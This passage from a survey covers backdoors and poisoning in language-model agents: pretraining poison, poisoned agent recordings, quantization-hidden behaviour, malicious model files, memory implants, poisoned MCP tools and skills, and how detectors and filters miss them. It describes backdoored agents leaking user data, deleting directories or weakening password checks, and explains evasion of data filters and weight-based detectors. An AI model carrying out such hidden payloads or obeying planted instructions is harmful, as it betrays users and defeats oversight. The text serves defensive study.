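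However, the researchers tested the ordinary and rare triggers with different kinds of request, which makes the results harder to compare. The prompts for the ordinary trigger were requests to set something up, and the paper's example explicitly asks for a remote setup script. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything, because these might set off the behaviour by themselves. A malicious download is surely easier to insert when the request already calls for a download. The paper reports no test of the poisoned models on the same setup requests with a different file path, so it is hard to say how much of the 92.7 per cent is due to the path and how much to the type of request.

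The study also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the output, and the researchers did not run the commands. They had another language model judge a sample, and it rated 98.5 per cent of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger and 93.7 per cent of those produced with the rare one as likely to work. Whether the commands would do damage depends on the harness; for example, a sandbox without network access would stop the download.

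### Comparing the amounts of poison

The main experiments used a great deal of poison. A share of 0.1 per cent of 100 billion text tokens is 100 million, or roughly 500,000 documents. In single training runs of the 4-billion model with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts:

| Share of the data | Poisoned text tokens | Success within 32 attempts | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
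| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest amount worked slightly better than an amount twenty times as large, which the researchers attributed to chance. A rate of 0.07 per cent is about 22 outputs in 32,000. The backdoor is weak, but the same prompts without the trigger produced no commands.

The amount of text in the lowest row is close to the 420,000 text tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. About the same amount of text that reliably produced gibberish in their study produced a command in fewer than one attempt in a thousand here. The experiments also differ in other ways. Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, and Hu's group spread the text over 2,500 shorter documents.

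Hu and colleagues also trained five models, covering all three sizes, with 250 poisoned documents each. None produced the command on any prompt, even in 32 attempts. This does not contradict the earlier result, because these documents averaged only about 200 text tokens and so contained roughly an eighth as much poison. But no one has yet shown that 250 documents can plant a command.

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains the result of one run. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion text tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8 per cent with the rare trigger in 32 attempts. In the main experiment, models of that size saw ten times as many poisoned documents, at four times the share of the data, yet the best of the three reached 9.4 per cent. The difference may be luck, or the additional clean text in the main experiment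 may have weakened the backdoor.

### What this means for frontier models

The two studies show that pretraining poison can plant more than gibberish. They leave open whether planting a command takes a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the data, which matters at the scale of a frontier model. A fixed 100 million tokens of poison would be less than 0.0007 per cent of the 15.1 trillion text tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining. A share of 0.1 per cent would be 15 billion text tokens, or some 75 million documents of the length that Hu's group used.

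Even the smaller amount would take a lot of work. Graf and colleagues estimate about 750 attempts per surviving page, so placing 500,000 documents through comment sections alone would take about 375 million attempts. An attacker could publish whole websites instead. Hu's group did not have to get past any filter, because they inserted their documents into an already-filtered corpus.

Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with size and did not level off. Three sizes are weak evidence for this, and all three models were trained on the same 100 billion text tokens, so the smaller ones had much more data for their size. In research on fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that the effectiveness of attacks depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with scale. In their own tests, a backdoor meant to carry over between languages failed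 completely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, though earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger ones. Tests on small models may therefore understate the danger of some attacks.

Production training also differs from the experiment. Hu's group did not test whether a backdoor survives a middle stage of training like K2-Horizon's.

### Poisoned recordings of agents at work

An attacker who can reach an agent's training data needs far fewer examples. The first experiments are now dated but established the basic idea. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguished attacks on what a model writes from attacks on what an agent does. A backdoored agent's output may look harmless until a tool acts on it. The paper also distinguished two ways an attacker can deliver the trigger, either by typing it into an agent they can access or by leaving it somewhere the agent will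 look, such as a product listing.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters for server administration, web browsing and online shopping. The agents took the attacker's action in at least 85 per cent of cases when the trigger was present, and never when it was absent. After further fine-tuning on clean data, which was tried on backdoored agents for two of these jobs, the attack still succeeded in at least 90 per cent of cases. The study provides little evidence of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Its text gives the poisoned share as half the training data, but a table lists the same results under 100 per cent. The success rates for server administration are also all multiples of five, which suggests a very small test set.

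*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides better figures. Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a larger agent's inputs and actions at each step. The researchers added recordings in which a trigger appears and the agent responds by sending the user's information to an outside server. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these recordings and about 4,000 clean examples to handle customer requests for a simulated shop.

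The backdoor appeared suddenly as the number of poisoned examples rose: it never worked with 40, worked in 1 per cent of tasks with 80, and worked in 97 per cent with 100, or 2.5 per cent of the data. These rates are based on one run of each task, averaged over three trials, so they are comparable to the single-attempt figures from Hu's group. For agents that browse websites, the smallest number of examples with any effect was 225, and with 454 the backdoor worked 99 per cent of the time. These thresholds are lower than the 750 to 1,000 examples that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for their hidden tool call, which suggests that no single threshold applies to all payloads and training methods.

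At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the attack succeeded in 47 per cent of shopping tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99 per cent for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Boisvert and colleagues then tested an attack in which the attacker cannot access the dataset and controls only a web page or tool that the teacher happens to use while the developer is recording it. The page contains hidden instructions, the teacher follows them, and the recording of its mistake goes into the training data. A prompt injection that would normally affect one session thus changes the student's weights. For the browsing agent, other models labelled each recording with a goal and discarded those that did not make sense, but poisoned recordings still made up 2.3 per cent of the dataset.

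The trigger here was the injected text itself, which an untrained student might obey anyway. The researchers tested the student before fine-tuning, and the injection worked in 17 per cent of shop tasks and 41 per cent of browsing tasks. After fine-tuning, it worked in 100 and 92 per cent respectively. The attack therefore strengthened an existing weakness instead of creating a new one, which is less alarming than a fully hidden backdoor but still useful to an attacker.

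The choice of action also affected how well the agent did its assigned tasks. When the payload sent the browsing agent to the attacker's website, the attack succeeded in 69 per cent of tasks, but the agent completed only 5 per cent of its assigned tasks because it had left the site it needed. Leaking data interferes much less with the task, which also explains why reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor from the shop agent. Three rounds on 200 clean tasks raised task success from 35 to 45 per cent and left attack success at 99.6 per cent. The training did not discourage the hidden behaviour because the reward depended only on completing the task and none of the tasks contained the trigger.

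### Coding agents that reason before they act

The models in these fine-tuning studies mostly did short tasks and had little training in step-by-step reasoning. Syros and colleagues attacked the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, newer models that write out their reasoning before each action. The attacker in their study controls both the training data and the training method, then publishes the model for others to download.

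The researchers started with about 2,400 recordings of correctly solved coding tasks and added poisoned recordings equal to 25 or 50 per cent of that number. Each poisoned recording had a clean counterpart without the trigger. One payload deleted the working directory, another leaked the user's later commands, and the third opened a connection that let an attacker control the machine. Unlike Hu's group, they ran the agents in real harnesses inside a sandbox and counted an attack as successful only if the payload took effect.

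On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of runs. On five unfamiliar public code repositories, it succeeded in 33 to 63 per cent of runs with the smaller amount of poison and 84 to 95 per cent with the larger. These rates are for single attempts and exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. Testing only on familiar tasks would have made the weaker backdoor look almost as reliable as the stronger one.

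The backdoor depended on the model's written reasoning. In most experiments, the poisoned recordings included a remark by the model acknowledging the trigger. When the researchers left these remarks out, the backdoor's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 95 to 1 per cent for the smaller model and from 84 to 0 per cent for the larger. The researchers conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Their figures support this, as 600 to 1,200 poisoned recordings is a lot for a dataset of this size.

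Fine-tuning on the poisoned data also made the models worse at their job. The smaller one fell from 42.9 to 38.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, so the researchers added a short phase of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. This raised the score to 40.9 per cent, and on a second benchmark the model scored 35.6 per cent, against the original's 31.0. Attack success stayed at about 96 per cent. The paper presents such improvements as an incentive for victims to adopt the model. But the original model had not received the extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the backdoor's effect on performance. The larger model did not really recover. It fell from 54.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified to a final 47.3, although much of the gap came from tasks that ran out of time.

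A backdoor learned in one harness also worked in others, though less often. Syros and colleagues made their poisoned recordings in Anthropic's Claude Code, where the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of runs for the smaller model and 91 per cent for the larger. The rates were 74 and 77 per cent in Pi, an open-source harness that gives the model a similar tool for running commands, and 37 and 63 per cent in Codex, where the model must write commands in a different form.

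The researchers also deliberately tied the backdoor to one harness by training the models to act only if the trigger was present and the harness offered a particular tool. With the tool, the attack succeeded in 63 per cent of runs for the smaller model and 95 per cent for the larger. The attack never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. A company could therefore test such a model with the exact trigger and still miss the backdoor if it used a different harness from the one its developers use.

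## Poisoning after training: model files, memory, documents and tools

The backdoors described so far are in a model's weights. But a deployed agent also depends on the code that opens the model file, the notes saved from earlier tasks, the documents it searches and the tools it can call. An attacker who can change any of these may cause lasting malicious behaviour without training a model.

Researchers call most of these attacks poisoning too. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "memory poisoning" and "skill poisoning", although it assumes an attacker who cannot change the model's parameters. Because each kind of attack needs a different clean-up, it is clearer to keep "model poisoning" for altered training data or weights. A lasting malicious instruction in memory, a document or a tool description is a contextual implant, and malicious code in a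 model file or a plugin is ordinary malware.

| Location | Who can put it there | What persists | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including adapters, merges and compressed copies | Anyone who supplies training data or publishes a copy | Altered numbers, which pass into models built from them | Going back to weights from before the change |
| Executable code in a model file | Anyone who publishes the file | Whatever the code installed or stole when it ran | Rebuilding the machine and replacing its credentials |
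| Memory or document store | Anyone whose text the agent saves or searches | The entry, and any later entries that repeat it | Deleting the entry and all its copies |
| Tool descriptions, skills and plugins | The publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | Text or code that the harness loads again for later tasks | Uninstalling the tool and undoing what it changed |

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 attacks from 98 sources in a similar way. It counts two attacks through the same file as different if one needs the model to follow text and the other needs a computer to run code. The most common combination it lists, with 33 attacks, is an instruction in a tool description that takes effect when the agent chooses or calls a tool. Thirteen attacks sat in weights, adapters or templates until a trigger activated them. These numbers reflect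 what researchers have written about, which may differ from what attackers do.

### Adapters, merges and compressed copies

Few companies run a model exactly as its developer released it. Most download versions that other people have adapted, combined or shrunk, and each of those people had a chance to poison the weights.

Merging an adapter usually adds a small correction $\Delta$ to a block of the original weights $W$, so the model uses $W+\Delta$. A backdoor in $\Delta$ therefore enters the model even if the original weights were clean. The company can remove it by restoring $W$, if it kept a copy.

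Merging whole models takes a weighted average of their parameters, which can dilute a backdoor that only one of them contains. But an attacker can design a backdoor to survive merging with clean models, as Zhang and colleagues did for image classifiers in *BadMerging* (2024).

Compression creates a gap between the model that someone tests and the one that a company runs. Quantisation, the usual method, rounds each weight so that it takes up less space. In its simplest form, with a step of size $s$, a weight $w$ becomes

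$$Q(w)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed how an attacker can use this rounding to hide bad behaviour. The researchers first trained a model to misbehave, then retrained it to behave normally while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The full-size model looked harmless, but the bad behaviour returned when a user compressed it. A company that tests only the full-size model can therefore miss bad behaviour in the compressed copy it deploys.

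### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can publish a file that rebuilds the weights correctly and also runs a command the attacker chose.

That command runs as soon as a program loads the file, before the model produces any output, and it can run even if the model itself is not poisoned. It has the loading program's permissions, so at the example company it might read the cloud API key or install a program that survives a restart. Deleting the file afterwards does not undo any of this.

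JFrog, a software security company, reported in 2024 that it had found about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code of this kind. One opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's machine.

Safer formats contain no executable instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores a short list of each block's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, so the weights file can't run code. However, some models also come with separate Python code, and a user who allows that code to run is exposed again.

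A safe format does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which the loader reproduces exactly. The poisoned agents that Syros and colleagues trained would behave the same way after loading from either format. "Safe" here means that opening the file is harmless, not that the model will behave safely once the harness gives it tools.

Some attacks fall between the two. A model usually comes with a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges messages into a prompt. Truong-Le and colleagues list templates among the places where an attacker can hide a backdoor. A malicious template could add an instruction to the prompt whenever a certain phrase appears. From the outside, this would look like a backdoor in the weights, but replacing the template would remove it.

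### From a customer's sentence to a standing instruction

Memory implants go through four steps: write, store, retrieve and act. At the example company, a customer could claim in a support ticket that the developers always send copies of error logs to a certain outside address.

A model often writes the harness's notes by summarising the session, and the summary may record the customer's line as a preference of the development team. The store would then contain a false rule, with no record that it came from someone outside the team.

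A later task begins with a new prompt, so the original ticket is gone. Many memory systems choose which notes to add by turning the request $q$ and each note $m$ into lists of numbers, $e(q)$ and $e(m)$, that represent their meaning. They then compare the two:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(m)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(m)\rVert}$$

The harness adds the notes with the highest scores to the prompt. If a developer asks for help with error logs, those notes will probably include the false rule, and the agent may send the logs. Prompt injection becomes a contextual implant when the harness saves the note.

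A searchable store of company documents works much the same way, except that the attacker may be able to skip the first step by editing a shared page. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attack of this type. The researchers searched for a trigger phrase that would make any request containing it closely match their poisoned entries. With less than 0.1 per cent of the store poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average. However, the attacker needed write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into a request. The models are now old, but retrieval still works on the same principle.

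Later work removed the need for write access. In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves its past interactions and reuses them as examples for all users. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to produce and save records containing false reasoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports an injection success rate of 98.2 per cent, which measures only whether the records are written to memory. The attack does not work if each user has a separate memory.

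### Memory attacks on newer models

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps separately. In the study, the attacker controls only a document that a user gives to an assistant, and wants the assistant to save an invented fact about that user. An automated search produced a reusable template into which the attacker could insert any invented fact.

In 200 tests, the invented facts were meant to change how an agent would later use its tools. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false fact in 91.5 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 88.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 6.5 per cent, often because it explicitly refused. The risk depends on the harness as well as the model, since the rate for GPT-5.5 fell to 46.5 per cent when a separate program decided what to save.

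The researchers then placed false memories among genuine ones and started new sessions. When the new request was related to the false memory, the system retrieved it 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Once it was in the prompt, the agents acted on it 60 to 89 per cent of the time. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13 and 18 per cent. The full attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of tests with related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5 per cent with unrelated ones.

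Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public website for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24 of them planted the memory. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so this success rate is not directly comparable with the 6.5 per cent. The result shows that the attack carries over to a real product, but it is little evidence of how often a fresh attempt would work.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added one malicious passage to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. Every later task started with a fresh prompt, so only memory could carry the passage forward.

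The following results are for 93 sequences, with passages that another model had refined for each memory system:

| Memory system | Sequences in which it stored the passage | Later tasks in which it retrieved the passage | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
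| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The figures for storing and retrieving include fragments that kept only part of the passage's meaning, so they flatter the attacker somewhat. The fourth column is the product of two things: how often the system retrieved the passage, and how often the agent then obeyed it. For A-MEM, the second figure was 47.1 per cent:

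$$0.934\times 0.471\approx 0.440$$

Graphiti did best because of its retrieval step. It stored the passage every time, but its searches return short facts about how things are related rather than the original text. In one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the malicious instruction. Mem0 lost some passages before storing them, probably because it first uses a model to extract facts.

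In all five systems, agents given the refined passages carried out the attack more often in later tasks than in the task where they first read the passage. With Mem0, the rate was 9.7 per cent in the first task and 21.0 per cent in later ones, so a tester who watched only the first task would have badly underestimated the attack. This difference is partly by design, because the refinement process selected for later effects. With unrefined passages, agents carried out the attack more often in the first task.

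The test conditions also favoured the attacker because memory started empty. When Yang and colleagues filled it with about 48 ordinary conversations beforehand and mixed tasks from all four areas, the attack affected between 0 and 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Letta, which has the highest rate in the table, dropped to zero. But Memora's 5.3 per cent was spread widely enough that 45.2 per cent of its task sequences still contained at least one successful attack.

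Implants can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false rule may save a note about doing so, creating a second entry that looks like a precedent. In A-MEM, 63 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned entries retrieved at least one of these secondary entries. Deleting only the original note would have left them in place.

Other tests start with memory that is already contaminated, so they measure only the last two steps. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models this way and found unsafe outcomes in an average of 42 per cent of tasks. The rate was 3.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 38.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 67.3 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every run, so its own result needs an independent check. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned memory changed the response in 55 to 67 per cent of cases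 across ten agents. Text from tools or other agents did more harm than text typed by a user.

The average in *AgentCanary* for instructions hidden in web pages and emails was only 9 per cent. The tasks differ, so the 9 and 42 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the idea that models have learned to distrust outside text more than their own notes. This may be hard to fix without making agents less useful. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that saving and retrieving more helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

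### Poisoned tools and skills

The harness puts a description of every tool in the prompt. Many tools run on outside servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Whoever runs such a server writes the description and can include an instruction in it, such as to read a certain file before doing anything else. The model may follow this instruction even if it never calls the tool. The harness adds the description to every new prompt while the tool stays connected, and the server's operator can change the description after the company has approved it.

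A skill is a set of written directions for a particular job, often with scripts that the agent can run, so it can hold a contextual implant in its text, malware in its scripts, or both. To test how much this matters, Li, Wang and colleagues wrote malicious skills in two versions, one with the harmful action visible in the skill's description and one with it moved into a script.

Hiding the action raised the rate of unsafe outcomes from 29.4 to 82.4 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 and from 13.7 to 76.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. Across all twelve models, the average rate for hidden actions was 62 per cent, the highest of any attack in the study. Many of the models evidently judged a skill by its description and did not check the code. Ruan and colleagues got a similar figure, 60.5 per cent, for an undefended agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

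An attacker can tamper with an agent's tools without deceiving the model. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. It was available on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, but Postmark had not published it. After fifteen harmless versions, the package's author released one with an extra line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The agent's request and the confirmation it received would both look normal.

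The malware was in a tool, so no backdoor test of the model could have found it. A review of the package at installation would also have found nothing if the company had installed one of the first fifteen versions. The author later deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from machines that already had it.

### One log entry, several causes

Suppose the example company discovers that its agent has weakened the password check in the login code. The repository's log shows the time, the changed file and the agent's access token. The agent had been working on a customer's ticket.

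A backdoor in the weights, triggered by a phrase in the ticket, could have caused this. So could a false rule in memory, a planted page in the company's documents, or an instruction injected into a tool description or the ticket itself. Malicious code from the model file could also have taken the access token from the harness and made the change directly. In each case, the repository would have received a valid request with a valid token, and its log entry would look the same. Li, Wang and colleagues classify routes into an agent separately from harms because several routes can lead to the same harm.

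The harness can keep a better record by saving every full prompt and tool call. An investigator can then search the text that the model received for the false rule, planted page or altered description. Malicious code that used the token directly would leave a change in the repository with no matching tool call. If the weights contained a backdoor, the record would contain a normal-looking prompt followed by a harmful request from the model.

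However, finding nothing suspicious in the prompt is weak evidence of a backdoor, because an instruction can be phrased as an innocent fact. The investigator could run the same prompt again with the memory removed, then with the tools' original descriptions, then with a different model. Each comparison needs many runs, because Hu and colleagues found that a payload often fails to appear even when the trigger is present. Chu notes that an attacker can install a payload weeks before it takes effect. By then, the company may have deleted the log of the session that saved the note.

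A repair based on the wrong diagnosis leaves the cause in place. If the malicious instruction is in memory, replacing the weights won't help, because the harness will pass the same instruction to the new model. Clearing the memory likewise leaves poisoned weights in place. The research offers little guidance on repair and recovery. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 14 repair a compromised system and two deal with recovery afterwards.

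## Detecting and removing a planted behaviour

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they almost never contain its trigger, and there are usually too many possible triggers to try them all.

### What a million clean prompts would show

Suppose the trigger is one combination of three terms, in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{3}=\frac{10{,}000\times 9{,}999\times 9{,}998}{6}\approx 1.67\times 10^{11}$$

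Testing every combination, one per prompt, would take about 167 billion prompts, or more than five years at 1,000 prompts a second. A million prompts would have about one chance in 167,000 of including the right combination.

If the million prompts were a random sample of normal requests, a clean result would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three in a million such requests trigger the payload. This helps estimate how often ordinary users would trigger it by accident, but is of little use for estimating the risk of an attack, because an attacker chooses what to write in a support ticket.

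Longer prompts help if the three terms only have to appear somewhere in the text. A prompt of 100 random terms contains 161,700 three-term combinations, so a million such prompts would cover about 62 per cent of all combinations. But the trigger doesn't always activate the backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the rare trigger produced the payload in only 1.8 per cent of single attempts, even in the largest models. At that rate, the million long prompts would have less than a 2 per cent chance of exposing the backdoor.

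A trigger doesn't have to be a set of words. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or several short strings spread across a conversation. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents receive the user's location and network address in their standing instructions, and some of the backdoors respond to a particular city or range of addresses. A tester in a different city would not trigger a city-based backdoor, whatever phrases they typed.

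Backdoors are often imprecise, which helps the tester. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set them off. The figure of 167 billion is therefore a worst case that assumes only the exact combination works.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering is meant to remove poisoned examples before the model trains on them. The defender needs access to the training data, so the example company could filter its own fine-tuning examples but not the data used to train the weights it downloaded. Common filters look for words that occur unusually often, or have another language model read each example and reject suspicious ones.

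In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that these filters stopped standard poisoning attacks, then built an attack that the filters could not stop. The researchers told a "teacher" model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer tens of thousands of general questions briefly. They discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers, with entries such as a temperature conversion. Models trained on it still began to name the target as their favourite, even when they came from a different company than the teacher's.

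None of the 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack. In one, the filtering model had a full description of the attack. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on the poison sorted examples into five categories with only about 30 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 20 per cent. A version of the attack that needed a password to activate also survived the strongest defences. Audits of the finished models sometimes caught the attack, but they did worse on the password version.

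The effect varied widely across three additional models, which named Ronald Reagan as a favourite between 6 and 96 per cent of the time, compared with zero after clean training. The planted behaviour was also a preference rather than a tool call, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poison. Success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas in the experiments by Souly and colleagues it depended on the number of poisoned documents. The attack is therefore a danger mainly to a company that takes a whole dataset from one untrusted source, and a few hundred such examples in a web-scale corpus would probably have no effect.

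### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to work backwards from it to the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that this was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. But they also warn that language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that in a public competition, methods that searched for triggers by repeatedly adjusting a trial input recovered only about 16 per cent of them, about as many as sampling random sentences did.

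Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search by making the model leak its training data. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, and a poisoned model tends to respond with fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts recurring strings from this output, runs the model on each one, and ranks the strings by how strongly they produce three effects.

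One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the prompt influence the next text token. A trigger draws attention to itself almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is a fall in the entropy of the output,

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of output $y$. A request for a poem has many plausible answers and so a high entropy, while a trigger that always produces the same sentence brings it close to zero. The scanner also exploits the imprecision of backdoors, since part of a trigger often works as well as the whole.

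The method needs the model's weights but no further training and no knowledge of the payload. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false positives. The method works best when the payload is a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that when the payload was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the method found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

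An outside test raised doubts about the scanner's first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked training examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. If the model doesn't leak the trigger, the scanner has nothing to rank. The test covered only one backdoor, so it doesn't refute Microsoft's figures, but it suggests that they depend on how the attacker planted the behaviour. Nobody has shown that the scanner would find Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which was spread over about 500,000 differently worded documents.

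Unreliable backdoors may also be harder to detect. In one TrojAI round, four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When Reese and colleagues tried the detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to chance. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference to detection.

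Detection can also produce false alarms. A model can learn an accidental shortcut that behaves much like a planted trigger, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural Trojan". *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that its scanner mistook a harmless tutorial on text encoding for a payload. The scanner rates a clean model "suspicious" when it finds anomalies but no harmful action, which leaves a company unsure whether it can use the model.

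### Reading internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading them, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, and a high score $s(x)$ suggests that the backdoor is active. To learn $w$ and $b$, the defender usually needs examples of both the model's normal behaviour and its planted behaviour.

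Researchers often measure probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen ordinary one. In the TrojAI experiments, the best probes averaged 0.998 when the payload always came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that exceeded 0.99 using only generic contrasting sentences, without examples of the trigger. A company could use such a probe to detect that its agent is about to misbehave, even if nobody ever identifies the trigger.

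These results come from models with known backdoors, so the researchers could check the probe. An attacker's backdoor may also make harmful requests harder to detect. The neuron-pruning study found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A probe that looks for signs of harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

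Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs no examples of misbehaviour. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts do not contain the trigger, the second model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and examines those where their activations differ most.

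On eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. But a defender does not have the trigger, and prompts that only resembled it scored 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method still ranked relevant prompts far higher than chance. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That assumption seems reasonable for a backdoor about a popular book series, but less so for a trigger made of unusual characters.

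### Comparing weights with a trusted parent

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the defender trusts the base, the difference between the two sets of weights shows what fine-tuning changed. Khilar's method examines this difference, $\Delta W$, without running the fine-tuned model, which may be malicious.

For each text token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method takes $x_k$, the numbers that represent the token when it reaches a given layer of the base model, and measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on them:

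$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert$$

This raw score mostly reflects the base model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ from a handful of clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The text token with the highest $z$ at any of the layers examined, leaving out punctuation and short fragments, is the method's single guess at part of the trigger. Khilar also built attacks to defeat it:

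| What the attacker did | Models in which the guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then disguised this with clean training | 10 of 12 |
| Left more layers unchanged than the method examines | 4 of 8 |
| Did the same, then filled those layers with noise or with changes from a clean model | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

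Neither filling the layers with noise nor training against the score weakened the backdoor. In all eight models from the last row, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the model. A defender who accepted ten candidates instead of one would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

The models had at most about 500 million parameters and learned one artificial task. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis performs much worse on large, complex models, and Khilar cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The comparison also depends on the parent model being clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, both models contain it and subtracting their weights removes the evidence.

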